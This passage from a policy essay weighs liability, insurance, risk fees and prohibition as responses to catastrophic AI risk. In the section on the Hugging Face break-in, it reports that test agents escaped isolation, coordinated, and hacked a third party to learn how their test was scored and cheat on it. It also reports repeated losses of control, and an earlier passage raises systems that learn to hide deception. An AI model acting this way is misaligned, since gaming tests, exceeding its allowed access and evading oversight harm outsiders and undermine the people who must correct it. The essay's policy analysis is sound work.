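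Still, a developer might hold back even if it couldn't pay for all the harm it risked. If it thought its system had an even chance of causing a near miss that would bankrupt it, its expected loss would be half its value, and few shareholders would accept that. One reader of Weil's summary thought the prospect of bankruptcy would be enough to deter a company like Facebook. That is plausible for a rich company that expects early accidents. The threat would be much weaker for a small company with little to lose, or for one that expects no smaller accidents before a catastrophe.

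Even a perfectly calculated award would not satisfy Nozick. In the clinical trial, 100 patients receive the entire $2 billion, although the catastrophe would have harmed many other people. The farmer in Kenya gets nothing for the risk to his life. Courts could instead share a near-miss award among everyone at risk. An $800 billion award would give each of eight billion people $100. Since the chance of the award was 1 in 100, each person's expected payment would have been $1, which is the price of a 1 in a million risk at $1 million per life. Near-miss damages would then compensate people before any catastrophe, though whether they received the money would depend on chance, and those who thought the official price too low could still complain. Without such sharing, a follower of Nozick can support Weil's scheme as a way of reducing the risk, but can't treat it as payment for permission to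 impose it.

### Hiding the warnings and guessing the odds

A developer can avoid near-miss damages by making its systems safer, or by making near misses less common without making its systems safer. Suppose a company trains a system until it stops deceiving people in small matters where they are likely to catch it. The system might have become honest, or it might have learned to wait for a better opportunity. Replying to a reader, Weil concedes that liability could push companies to eliminate the warnings while doing little about the catastrophe, and says this is why the formula must give so much importance to *w*. But a court considers *w* only after a near miss, so if a company has suppressed the warnings, no case reaches the court.

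Companies might also conceal accidents, especially those that happen inside their own systems and injure no one outside the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) contrasts liability with offering developers immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. Immunity encourages openness but weakens the threat of damages.

The formula also requires juries to estimate *p*, which even experts cannot agree on. Weil answers that any policy to reduce the risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make it because the jury has seen how a particular system failed. The jury would estimate how much risk the developer should have recognised when it deployed that system, not the overall chance that AI will destroy humanity. Weil adds that juries can be inaccurate as long as they are not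 biased in one direction, since developers respond to the award they expect on average.

That last point fails when awards approach the limit of what a developer can pay. Suppose the correct award is $800 billion, but half of juries would award $80 billion and the other half $1,520 billion, so that the average award is correct. Bankruptcy would limit a developer worth $1 trillion to paying $1 trillion of the larger award, but nothing would raise the smaller one, so the developer's average payment would be only $540 billion.

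American law raises further obstacles. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. Judges also treat very high ratios of punitive to ordinary damages as a violation of due process, and in the clinical trial the ratio is 200 to 1. A legislature could drop the malice or recklessness requirement, but the due process limit would remain because it comes from the Constitution.

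### Should liability come first?

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in a 2024 article for the legal website Lawfare that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation of frontier AI. They doubted that liability could deal with very large harms. They also worried that strict liability would discourage innovation, that judges would develop the law too slowly, and that developers who underestimated the risk would carry on regardless.

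Weil replies that strict liability discourages a project only if its risks outweigh its benefits, and that governments can subsidise useful research directly if they want more of it. Because courts are slow, legislatures have reason to announce the rules early, since developers who expect to pay damages change their behaviour even if no one has sued. For overconfident developers, Weil proposes compulsory insurance, which forces them to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover them.

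Cristian Trout, who studies AI liability and insurance, gives a further reason for compulsory insurance in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). If several companies estimate the danger of the same kind of system, the company with the lowest estimate will tend to be the one that goes ahead, much as the bidder who most overvalues the prize tends to win an auction. An insurer has its own money at stake and can correct the underestimate.

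Trout and Weil disagree about how much a developer should owe. Trout would follow the law on nuclear power, which makes the operator alone liable, whether or not it was careless, but only up to a fixed limit that insurance can cover. This liability would apply to events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Van der Merwe and colleagues also saw a possible model in the American version of this law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The limit makes victims more likely to receive what the operator owes them. Weil objects that it also leaves the public to bear the largest losses, the ones a developer most needs a reason to prevent. Weil argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but that no rule could ensure the safety of frontier AI "short of enforcing a global ban" on models above some level of capability.

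This is a striking admission from someone who wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI policy. Weil argues that liability gives companies a reason to search for undiscovered safety measures. If they fail to find any, only the fear of paying damages would keep them from deploying a dangerous system, and they will not have to pay damages for a large enough catastrophe.

Weil also acknowledges that liability cannot reach some harms. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it, and OpenAI responds to the competition by rushing to release something dangerous. Meta would have helped cause the harm, but no court would make it pay. A developer might also move to a country that does not enforce American judgments, or a government might take over the leading companies.

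### The law in late 2026

The Trump administration has embraced liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's top AI adviser, expect existing liability law to work better than regulation. On 9 October a new White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

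Existing law may be inadequate for assigning liability when AI agents cause harm. Few precedents settle whether the developer or the user is responsible for what an agent does. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, notes that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Stanciuc also reports Weil's warning that if an agent did something criminal by human standards, current law might not make anyone liable.

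Senators discussed the gap at a hearing on rogue AI hacking on 30 September. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the Republican Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, argued that a company should be responsible if it recklessly makes a product that crashes a hospital's emergency room. Most other Republicans put more emphasis on competing with China. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that state tort law was flexible enough to cover some of these cases, but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

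Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, so victims would still have to prove some kind of fault.

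Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act a week after the hearing. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. This is the strict liability that Weil wants, but without compulsory insurance or near-miss damages, it does nothing about judgment-proof developers.

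A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, would go further by treating frontier development as an ultra-hazardous activity and making every frontier developer in the chain liable for a victim's entire loss. But this liability applies only when a model causes catastrophic harm, while Weil's scheme collects damages for near misses because catastrophes are too large to pay for. The bill would therefore be useful only for catastrophes whose damages developers could still afford, which excludes extinction.

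The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. They must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect, the causal link or both.

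The directive should help someone whose home burns down because of faulty software. However, it compensates only people, not companies, and only for harm that has already happened. It also does not make manufacturers liable for products they have not released, which is a serious gap for frontier AI because a system can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in a near miss?

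In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

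The damage was small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents gained access to five customer datasets, and that Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. A developer can easily pay for this kind of harm, as Weil's scheme requires. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million and for the agents' records but did not sue, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

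It is harder to say how much worse the incident could have been. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and that it had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. But hundreds of agents had worked together for days on something their developer had not asked for. California Attorney General Rob Bonta writes in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face reported the attack. Agents with a more harmful goal would have had the same amount of time to act before OpenAI found out.

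A jury applying Weil's formula would also have to choose *w*. OpenAI responded with more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring. These steps make another break-in less likely and might also contain a more dangerous system. But they don't remove the agents' tendency to attack outsiders for a test score, and a more capable system might get past them. A value of about one half seems reasonable, though a jury could easily choose one tenth.

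Suppose the jury decided that the tests had carried a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone. At $1 million per life, the expected loss would be $800 million. If some near miss of this kind was almost certain, and *w* was one half, the award would be $400 million, which OpenAI could pay. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, the award would be $4 trillion. The evidence from the incident hardly helps a jury choose between these probabilities, so the award would depend mostly on which experts it believed.

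The incident weakens the objection that no near miss will come before a catastrophe. Bonta writes that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If accidents are this common, each award can be low enough to collect. But Bonta also alleges that the company publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, which supports the worry about concealment. And frequent failures by today's agents are weak evidence that a system capable of disempowering humanity would fail in small ways first.

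California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but the suit will not test Weil's idea. Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, which in law means interfering with rights that a community shares. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that every major AI company has identified the same challenge, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

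If Bonta can prove that OpenAI knew of the danger and ignored it, Hugging Face might be able to show recklessness and claim punitive damages even under current law. But a court would base those damages mainly on what happened to Hugging Face, and would probably limit them to a small multiple of its losses.

The state wants restitution rather than damages, along with the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations, not on how close the agents came to causing a catastrophe. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalties would come to $400,000, but if it counted a million misled users instead, they would come to $5 billion.

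Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices he considers unlawful and to end the public nuisance. Such an order would be more like a prohibition than an award of damages, because it would restrict dangerous testing before a catastrophe and would work even if OpenAI could never pay for the harm it was risking.

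## Insurance and government backing

On page 78 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks whether others may forbid people to do something risky if those people lack the money or insurance to compensate anyone they hurt.

Suppose a student earns money by mowing lawns. Very rarely, a mower throws up a stone that could blind a passer-by, and the student could never pay $2 million in damages. If others may forbid people from imposing risks they couldn't compensate for, they may punish the student for mowing even if no stone ever hits anyone. Such a rule would apply to almost everything people do, and would leave the rich free to do things the poor could not. But if others may not forbid these risks, a blinded passer-by would not be fully compensated. Nozick finds both answers troubling and does not choose between them.

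Insurance makes the choice much easier for ordinary risks. The student can't pay $2 million but can probably afford a few dollars a month for a policy that would cover it. Massachusetts made car owners buy liability insurance in 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Under Nozick's Principle of Compensation, other people might have to help a driver who couldn't afford the premium. An AI developer could solve the problem in the same way, but only if someone could cover the harm it risks.

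### How insurance works

Suppose 1,000 factories each have a 10% chance every year of burning down a neighbour's $4,000 shed. An insurer that covers all of them can expect to pay for about 100 sheds a year, or $400,000. If the fires are independent, the total will fall between about $325,000 and $475,000 in 19 years out of 20. The insurer can therefore charge each owner a little over $400 a year and keep a modest reserve for bad years.

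This pooling fails when many losses happen at the same time. If all 1,000 furnaces contain the same part, there might be a 10% chance in any year that a defect in it sets every shed on fire. The insurer would still pay $400,000 a year on average, but in a year when the sheds burned it would owe $4 million, ten times what it had collected in premiums.

Insurance can also make people less careful, which economists call moral hazard. An owner with a flat premium of $400 gains nothing by buying the $200 spark guard from the earlier example, because the insurer pays for the shed either way. If the insurer inspects the furnace and charges only $80 when it has a guard, to match the lower expected damage, the owner saves $320 on the premium, which is more than the guard's price, and so buys the guard. Insurers can also refuse to cover furnaces without guards, or make owners pay part of each claim.

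Owners have little reason to buy any of this unless they would otherwise have to pay for the damage. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group on frontier AI, which had suggested that insurance alone could make companies bear the costs of their risks.

### Which AI risks can insurers cover?

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the insurer Swiss Re, published a set of criteria for deciding whether private companies can insure a risk. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) condense these criteria into six and apply them to AI. They report no financial interest in the insurers they discuss.

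They judge that a chatbot that invents facts meets all six criteria. They don't rate a cyberattack costing tens of billions of dollars or human extinction, but the same criteria give roughly these results:

| Criterion | Chatbot that invents facts | Cyberattack costing tens of billions | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses occur by chance | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Insurers can estimate their likelihood and size | Yes | Partly | No |
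| Losses are independent of one another | Yes | No | No |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Yes | Partly | No |
| Buyer and insurer can agree on a premium | Yes | For part of the loss | No |
| Policyholders don't cause losses deliberately or grow careless | Yes | Partly | Partly |

The chatbot's perfect score is slightly too high. CSIS notes that Air Canada lost only 812 Canadian dollars when its chatbot misled a customer, whereas Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI-written search summaries. Such a wide range makes the average loss hard to estimate. Still, one airline's chatbot can give bad advice without affecting other airlines, and a policy can limit what the insurer pays.

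A large cyberattack is harder to cover because it can hit thousands of policyholders at once. Leung and colleagues find the same problem with a fault in a widely used AI model. They think this risk fails the criteria for independence, limited loss and an affordable premium. The danger is greater because the market is concentrated. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments.

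Extinction is the extreme case of correlated losses, because every policyholder and the insurer would suffer the largest possible loss at the same time.

### How much can insurers pay?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the most useful estimate of the upper limit on private insurance. The largest single policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, pay out a few billion dollars. Some companies hold several, but Trout thinks no company's total cover exceeds $20 billion. In July 2026 Trout and colleagues likewise put the limit of private capacity in the low tens of billions. The terrorist attacks of September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it, which supports these figures.

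Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance but did not fund the 2025 research. The July report also has authors from the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon. These people would profit from a larger market, so they have little reason to understate how much insurers can cover.

A disaster can easily exceed the $20 billion limit without killing everyone. Trout and colleagues estimate that Covid-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health losses in the United States alone, which is more than 500 times the limit. If we value eight billion lives at $1 million each, the loss from extinction is 400,000 times the limit.

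The cover that AI companies can buy today is far smaller. The Washington think tank CSIS reported in September 2026 that specialised AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers have also asked to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of these requests. One insurer, W. R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because someone wrongly blamed AI for an accident. CSIS also reproduces an analysis of 14 kinds of AI risk across eight kinds of business insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded.

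That last figure overstates how far insurers have retreated, because insurance against employment claims wouldn't be expected to cover a stolen patent anyway. An insurer may also get permission for an exclusion without using it, and AIG has said that it has no plans to use its own. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, opposes broad exclusions because they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as happened with cyber insurance. Such a market may well solve the problem for chatbots, but it would not help with losses larger than the whole insurance industry can absorb.

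Requiring developers to have full cover for the harm they risk would therefore stop any project with a real chance of causing extinction, because a frontier developer could not buy that cover at any price. The student can meet the same requirement for a few dollars a month.

### Does insurance make companies safer?

A less demanding rule could require developers to insure against the disasters that insurers can cover. The payouts would make little difference to the largest companies. When Trout wrote in 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so each could have paid a $20 billion claim itself. Insurance would be useful mainly if insurers made developers more careful.

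Trout argues that this happens when companies take too little care to begin with and insurers do enough about it to outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Frontier developers seem to meet the first condition for catastrophic risks. They are racing for a huge market, and their rivals get much of the benefit from any safety research they publish. One company's accident could turn the public against the whole industry, but each company would rather let the others pay to prevent such accidents. Companies already have a stronger motive to prevent product faults, because faults drive customers away.

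The second condition depends on who sells the insurance. Insurers that compete for customers may cut prices and overlook poor safety. A company may also insure itself through a subsidiary, known as a captive, which is hardly an independent check on its parent. Trout proposes that the law require catastrophe cover and ban captives, so that the few major developers share one specialised insurer. Ideally this would be a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders, so each developer would lose money if another were careless.

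In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes companies safer. Their main evidence is cyber insurance, where they found that insurers competed on price, made shallow demands and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped fund more attacks. CSIS largely accepts this history but thinks that better standards and shared incident records could produce a different result for AI. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI systems, sponsored the CSIS study, which recommends such checks.

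Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of using a yearly questionnaire, and they require precautions such as two-step login. Even an insurer that can't tell careful developers from careless ones can charge developers more if they do more of a risky activity. Trout concedes that paying for good lawyers can be cheaper than preventing accidents. Some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from telling the customer what went wrong, because a written finding might prove negligence. To address this, Trout would require disclosure and make developers liable for catastrophes whether or not they were at fault.

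Trout's best evidence that insurers can price disasters they have rarely seen comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. The insurers were roughly right. However, 100 reactors accumulate 400 years of operation in four years, so experience could soon show which estimate was wrong, whereas nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk this way.

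Schwarcz and Wolff are probably right about what happens if governments leave the market alone, and Trout largely agrees that the market needs public intervention. The dispute is mainly over whether a specialised insurer would do better. The nuclear industry suggests it could, but that industry also has a strict regulator, so its improved safety isn't due to insurers alone.

### How nuclear insurance works

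In 1957 private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power at any price that electricity companies could pay. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which remains in force and divides the cost of an accident into layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The plant's private insurers | $500 million |
| Second | All reactor operators together | $13 billion |
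| Above both | The government | Congress decides after the accident |

Operators pay for the second layer only after an accident. The share is about $130 million for each of the roughly 100 American reactors, and operators owe it even if they did nothing wrong. They therefore have a financial reason to care about one another's safety. They also run a joint body that inspects plants and shares good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how this body once told a company's board and the federal regulator that managers had ignored warnings, which led to the dismissal of two top executives.

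The Act also caps operators' liability at the most insurance available to the industry, now about $13.5 billion, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). Countries in the Paris Convention on nuclear liability have a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists the minimum contributions as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together.

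CSIS thinks copying the American Act would work badly for AI. There are few reactors, their locations are known, and one agency oversees them all. A fault in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in every industry, and it would be harder to decide which losses belonged to the same disaster. These differences matter most for paying claims. For preventing accidents, the comparison with reactors is better than CSIS allows, because only a few companies train frontier models and an inspector could visit all of them.

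CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered scheme in which federal money becomes available only after developers and insurers have paid their share. It prefers this to the terrorism insurance program Congress created in 2002. Trout and colleagues call that program a straight subsidy, and it may have encouraged carelessness.

The cap is harder to defend. Trout argues that raising it far above $200 billion would not make developers much more careful, and would instead lead them to do less development. That is a disadvantage if frontier development is worth encouraging, but someone who thinks developers have no right to impose the risk would consider it the best result a liability rule could have.

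A cap also rules out full compensation from the operator when the damage exceeds the cap. If taxpayers made up the difference, Nozick would object that people who had no part in the project were being forced to pay for its risks.

### A government fee for dangerous training

A government can cover far larger losses than an insurer because it can tax and borrow. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government used this power poorly because its fees for backing nuclear plants depended only on a plant's maximum output. An operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

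*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes requiring anyone who trains a model above a certain size to pay the government a risk-based fee before each training run. In return, the government would cover disasters too large for private insurers. An agency would decide how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its probability in a regular survey.

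Developers have an obvious reason to give low estimates. Trout's solution is a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and also predicts how common every answer will be. An answer earns more if it proves more common than people predicted. In simplified form, its score is

ln(actual share / predicted share).

Suppose 30% of experts say the risk is above 1%, but the experts predicted, on average, that only 15% would. That answer scores ln(30/15), or about 0.69. If 40% give a lower answer and the average prediction was 50%, that answer scores ln(40/50), or about −0.22. People who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so if they think most others will answer honestly, they can expect to score best by doing the same. The government could also ignore a developer's own estimate when it sets that developer's fee.

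This method has an advantage over the prediction markets that Soares suggested because it scores answers against other answers, so it can reward experts without waiting to see whether an extinction occurs. But it rewards sincere opinions whether or not they are correct, and experts may share the same mistake. The government must also decide how to combine their answers. With the answers from the AI Impacts survey, a fee based on the mean would be more than three times as high as one based on the median.

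Trout would spend part of the fees on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with wide support. To find a project's total funding, the government adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the result. If one developer gives $4 million, the total is $4 million and the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the total is $16 million, of which the government provides $12 million. This encourages rivals to fund research that benefits all of them.

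The scheme can work as insurance only for disasters that leave a government able to pay. Trout acknowledges in a footnote that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks too. For those risks, the fee is a Pigouvian tax, a charge that makes people pay for the harm their activity does to others.

The tax could still change what developers do. At $1 million per life, a very large company could pay the roughly $8 billion due for a 1 in a million chance of extinction, but no company could pay for a 5% chance. Damages are a much weaker deterrent when a company can't pay them, but a fee due in advance can stop that company from starting. For risks as large as those in premise 3, the tax would effectively be a ban.

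Development that posed a smaller risk could go ahead, but the tax on it would go to researchers and public programmes. A follower of Nozick could count the tax as compensation only if everyone at risk received a large enough share of it, as in Soares's apocalypse insurance.

### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds let developers get cover from investors, who have more money than insurers. Suppose a developer needs $1 billion of cover against an AI system shutting down a national power grid. Investors put $1 billion into a trust, and the developer pays them $30 million a year on top of normal interest. If the grid fails in the way the contract describes, the trust pays the victims and the investors lose their money. Otherwise the investors get it back after a few years. The trust can pay victims even if the developer is bankrupt, because it already holds the money.

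If the bonds can be traded, their price may also reflect information about the risk. Investors who hear that a developer's systems keep escaping from tests would pay less for its bonds, and the developer would have to offer more interest on the next ones. Regulators and the public could watch the price, and the developer would have a reason to lower its interest costs by reducing the risk.

Trout and colleagues think this would work less well than it sounds. Investors know much less than developers about what happens inside the companies, so somebody would still have to do expensive inspections before investors could price the bonds sensibly. The bonds are also costly because every dollar of cover ties up a dollar of capital. In cyber insurance, they supply only about 0.5% of cover. Leung and colleagues point to the lack of a suitable trigger. For example, a contract could pay out whenever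 a major AI model was offline for two days, but some outages would do little harm and some disasters would happen while the model was working.

The bonds are no use against extinction, because the trust would need nearly 70 years of the world's output and would have nobody left to pay. Their price would also be a poor measure of the probability of extinction. An investor who expected a 1% chance of a grid failure and a 5% chance of human extinction would ask for extra interest only for the grid failure, because extinction would make money in an ordinary savings account just as worthless as the bonds.

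### Would preventing smaller disasters prevent extinction?

Insurance might still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly. Trout argues that if some insurable catastrophes have the same causes as extinction, preventing them should make extinction less likely. An insurer worried about another attack like the one on Hugging Face might insist on isolated test environments, constant monitoring and a reliable way to shut agents down. Those precautions could also help contain a system capable of much greater harm, unlike a filter that stops a chatbot from inventing legal cases.

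How much insurance reduces the risk of extinction depends on how much of that risk comes from dangers that also cause insurable disasters, and nobody has measured that share. The table assumes a 5% risk of extinction and shows how much would remain for different shares if insurers' demands reduced those dangers by half or by a factor of ten.

| Share of extinction risk with insurable causes | Risk left if insurers halve those dangers | Risk left if insurers cut them tenfold |
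|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.75% | 4.55% |
| 50% | 3.75% | 2.75% |
| 100% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

A tenfold cut is not absurd, because Trout reports that serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than that. But the bottom row is based on the assumption that every path to extinction has the same causes as some smaller disaster. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take control would be an exception, because insurers would have no earlier claims to learn from.

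Insurers would also have little financial reason to look for such a system. A precaution that halves a 1% chance of a $20 billion claim saves the insurer $100 million on average, but one that halves a 1% chance of extinction saves it nothing, because the insurer would never have paid. Insurers would therefore help developers prevent the most dangerous failures only where the same precautions also prevented smaller failures that insurers would have to pay for.

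Even this indirect benefit would be worth having, since cutting a 5% risk to 3.75% would save 100 million lives on average. But each person would still face a danger 375 times the highest threshold for concern that Hansson found, 1 in 10,000. Insurers would have to remove 99.8% of the 5% risk to reach that threshold.

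## Forms of prohibition and who may impose them

Damages and insurance probably can't reduce a 5% risk of extinction to a tolerable level, which is a reason to favour prohibition. But a prohibition can be permanent or last six months, and whoever imposes it needs the right to do so.

### Vetoes, damages and rights that nobody may sell

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguish three ways the law can protect what people have. Under a property rule, nobody may take a thing unless its owner agrees to a price, so the owner has a veto. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it if they pay damages set by a court or other outsider. Under a rule of inalienability, the owner may not sell it.

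The same house can have all three kinds of protection. A private buyer needs the owner's agreement, a government building a road can take the house at an official price, and the law won't enforce a sale the owner made while drunk.

Calabresi and Melamed also explain why the law punishes thieves instead of only charging them for what they took. If thieves had to pay only the value of the goods, anyone could replace an owner's veto with a liability rule by stealing.

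The best reason to prefer damages to a veto is that one stubborn person can block a deal that would benefit everyone. If a town wants to make a park out of land with 1,000 owners, each owner can hold out for most of the gain, and the town may never get its park. A developer who needed permission from eight billion people would have the same problem on a much larger scale. But a landowner who holds out wants a better price, while some people would refuse a 5% risk of death at any price. An official who set a price for them anyway would be overriding a sincere refusal, rather than just stopping someone from bargaining for more money.

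Nozick's rule is a liability rule, but it gives potential victims a veto when nobody can compensate them. It does not make life inalienable, because Nozick lets people consent to their own deaths and even thinks a free system would let them sell themselves into slavery.

A veto also protects people's control of their future from anyone who would seize it by force, but it doesn't stop them from gradually losing control by willingly selling their land and handing over their jobs. To prevent that, a government would need a rule of inalienability, such as a law that no AI system may own land or hold public office. Calabresi and Melamed think such rules can be justified when a sale harms outsiders, or when people want to protect themselves from their own future choices, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast. Someone who sells land to an AI system might harm outsiders by weakening humanity's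 control, but Nozick doesn't think outsiders have a right to that control.

| Version of the argument | Protection for a person's life | Protection for humanity's control of its future |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's compensation after the fact | In effect, a veto | A veto against force, but nothing against voluntary sales |
| Payment in advance at an official price | Damages | Damages, if people can still enforce payment |
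| Consent always required | A veto | A veto against force, but nothing against voluntary sales |
| Some rights are not for sale | Nobody may sell it | Nobody may sell it |

Locke applied the view in the last row to life, and a believer in the republican theory of liberty could extend it to humanity's control. Someone who wants to prevent a peaceful loss of control needs that view.

### A ban, a condition, a licence or a pause

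People who want to stop frontier AI may have very different policies in mind:

| Policy | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Nothing |
| Conditional prohibition | Proof that the risk is below a set level |
| Licence with power to block | A regulator's decision about a particular system |
| Timed pause | A date |

If developers can eventually reduce the risk to a tolerable level, the argument supports a conditional prohibition. Once they did, Premise 4 would be false, and a permanent ban would forbid something they had a right to do. A timed pause could allow development too soon, because it ends on schedule whether or not anyone has made AI safer.

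Suppose the risk of extinction is 5% and falls by a tenth each year. After a five-year pause it would still be about 3%, and it would take 59 years to reach 1 in 10,000, the highest threshold for concern that Hansson found. If the risk halved each year, it would take nine years. Nobody knows which rate is closer, so an end date chosen now would probably be wrong.

A licence can work like a conditional prohibition or be much weaker, depending on who has the burden of proof. If AI developers had to show that a system was safe before training it, as drug companies must before selling a new drug, the licence would be a conditional prohibition applied to one system at a time. If developers could go ahead unless a regulator proved the system dangerous, uncertainty about the risk would work in their favour. When some experts put the risk at 0.01% and others at 20%, neither side can prove much, so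 whoever has the burden of proof is likely to lose. Under the argument for prohibition, developers should bear that burden because they expose other people to the risk.

Proof of safety may be very hard to get. To be 95% confident that a machine fails less than once in 10,000 uses, an engineer needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Developers can't run trials in which extinction is a possible result. A conditional prohibition could therefore last for decades. It would still differ from a permanent ban, because it could end if people came to understand AI better.

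### Stopping people before they do harm

Nozick thinks people may sometimes act before harm occurs. He imagines someone wanting to punish a man who may be innocent (p. 56). If the chance of a mistake is high enough, the man's protective agency may stop the punishment until it finds out whether he is guilty.

This is a conditional prohibition. Nozick also suggests that people may announce that they won't let anyone punish them without first establishing their guilt. They might similarly announce that they won't let anyone do something that may carry a large risk of killing them without first establishing that it is safe. An AI developer would be in a weaker position than the would-be punisher, who at least believes that the person he wants to punish deserves it.

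The right to stop a dangerous act has limits. Nozick says that people acting in self-defence may use no more force than they need, and that the most they may use depends on how much harm they face. Shutting off a data centre's electricity would meet these conditions more easily than bombing it.

In chapter 6, Nozick considers whether a country may attack a neighbour that is growing stronger and might one day decide to invade. He tentatively suggests that people may not prohibit an act that would be harmless without a further major decision to do wrong, unless the act is a planned step towards that wrong. Buying advanced chips is harmless until someone decides to train a dangerous system on them. Training one could cause harm without any further decision, because the system could escape on its own. Nozick's principle therefore supports banning dangerous training, but not stopping people from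 owning chips they plan to use safely.

### Developers in other countries

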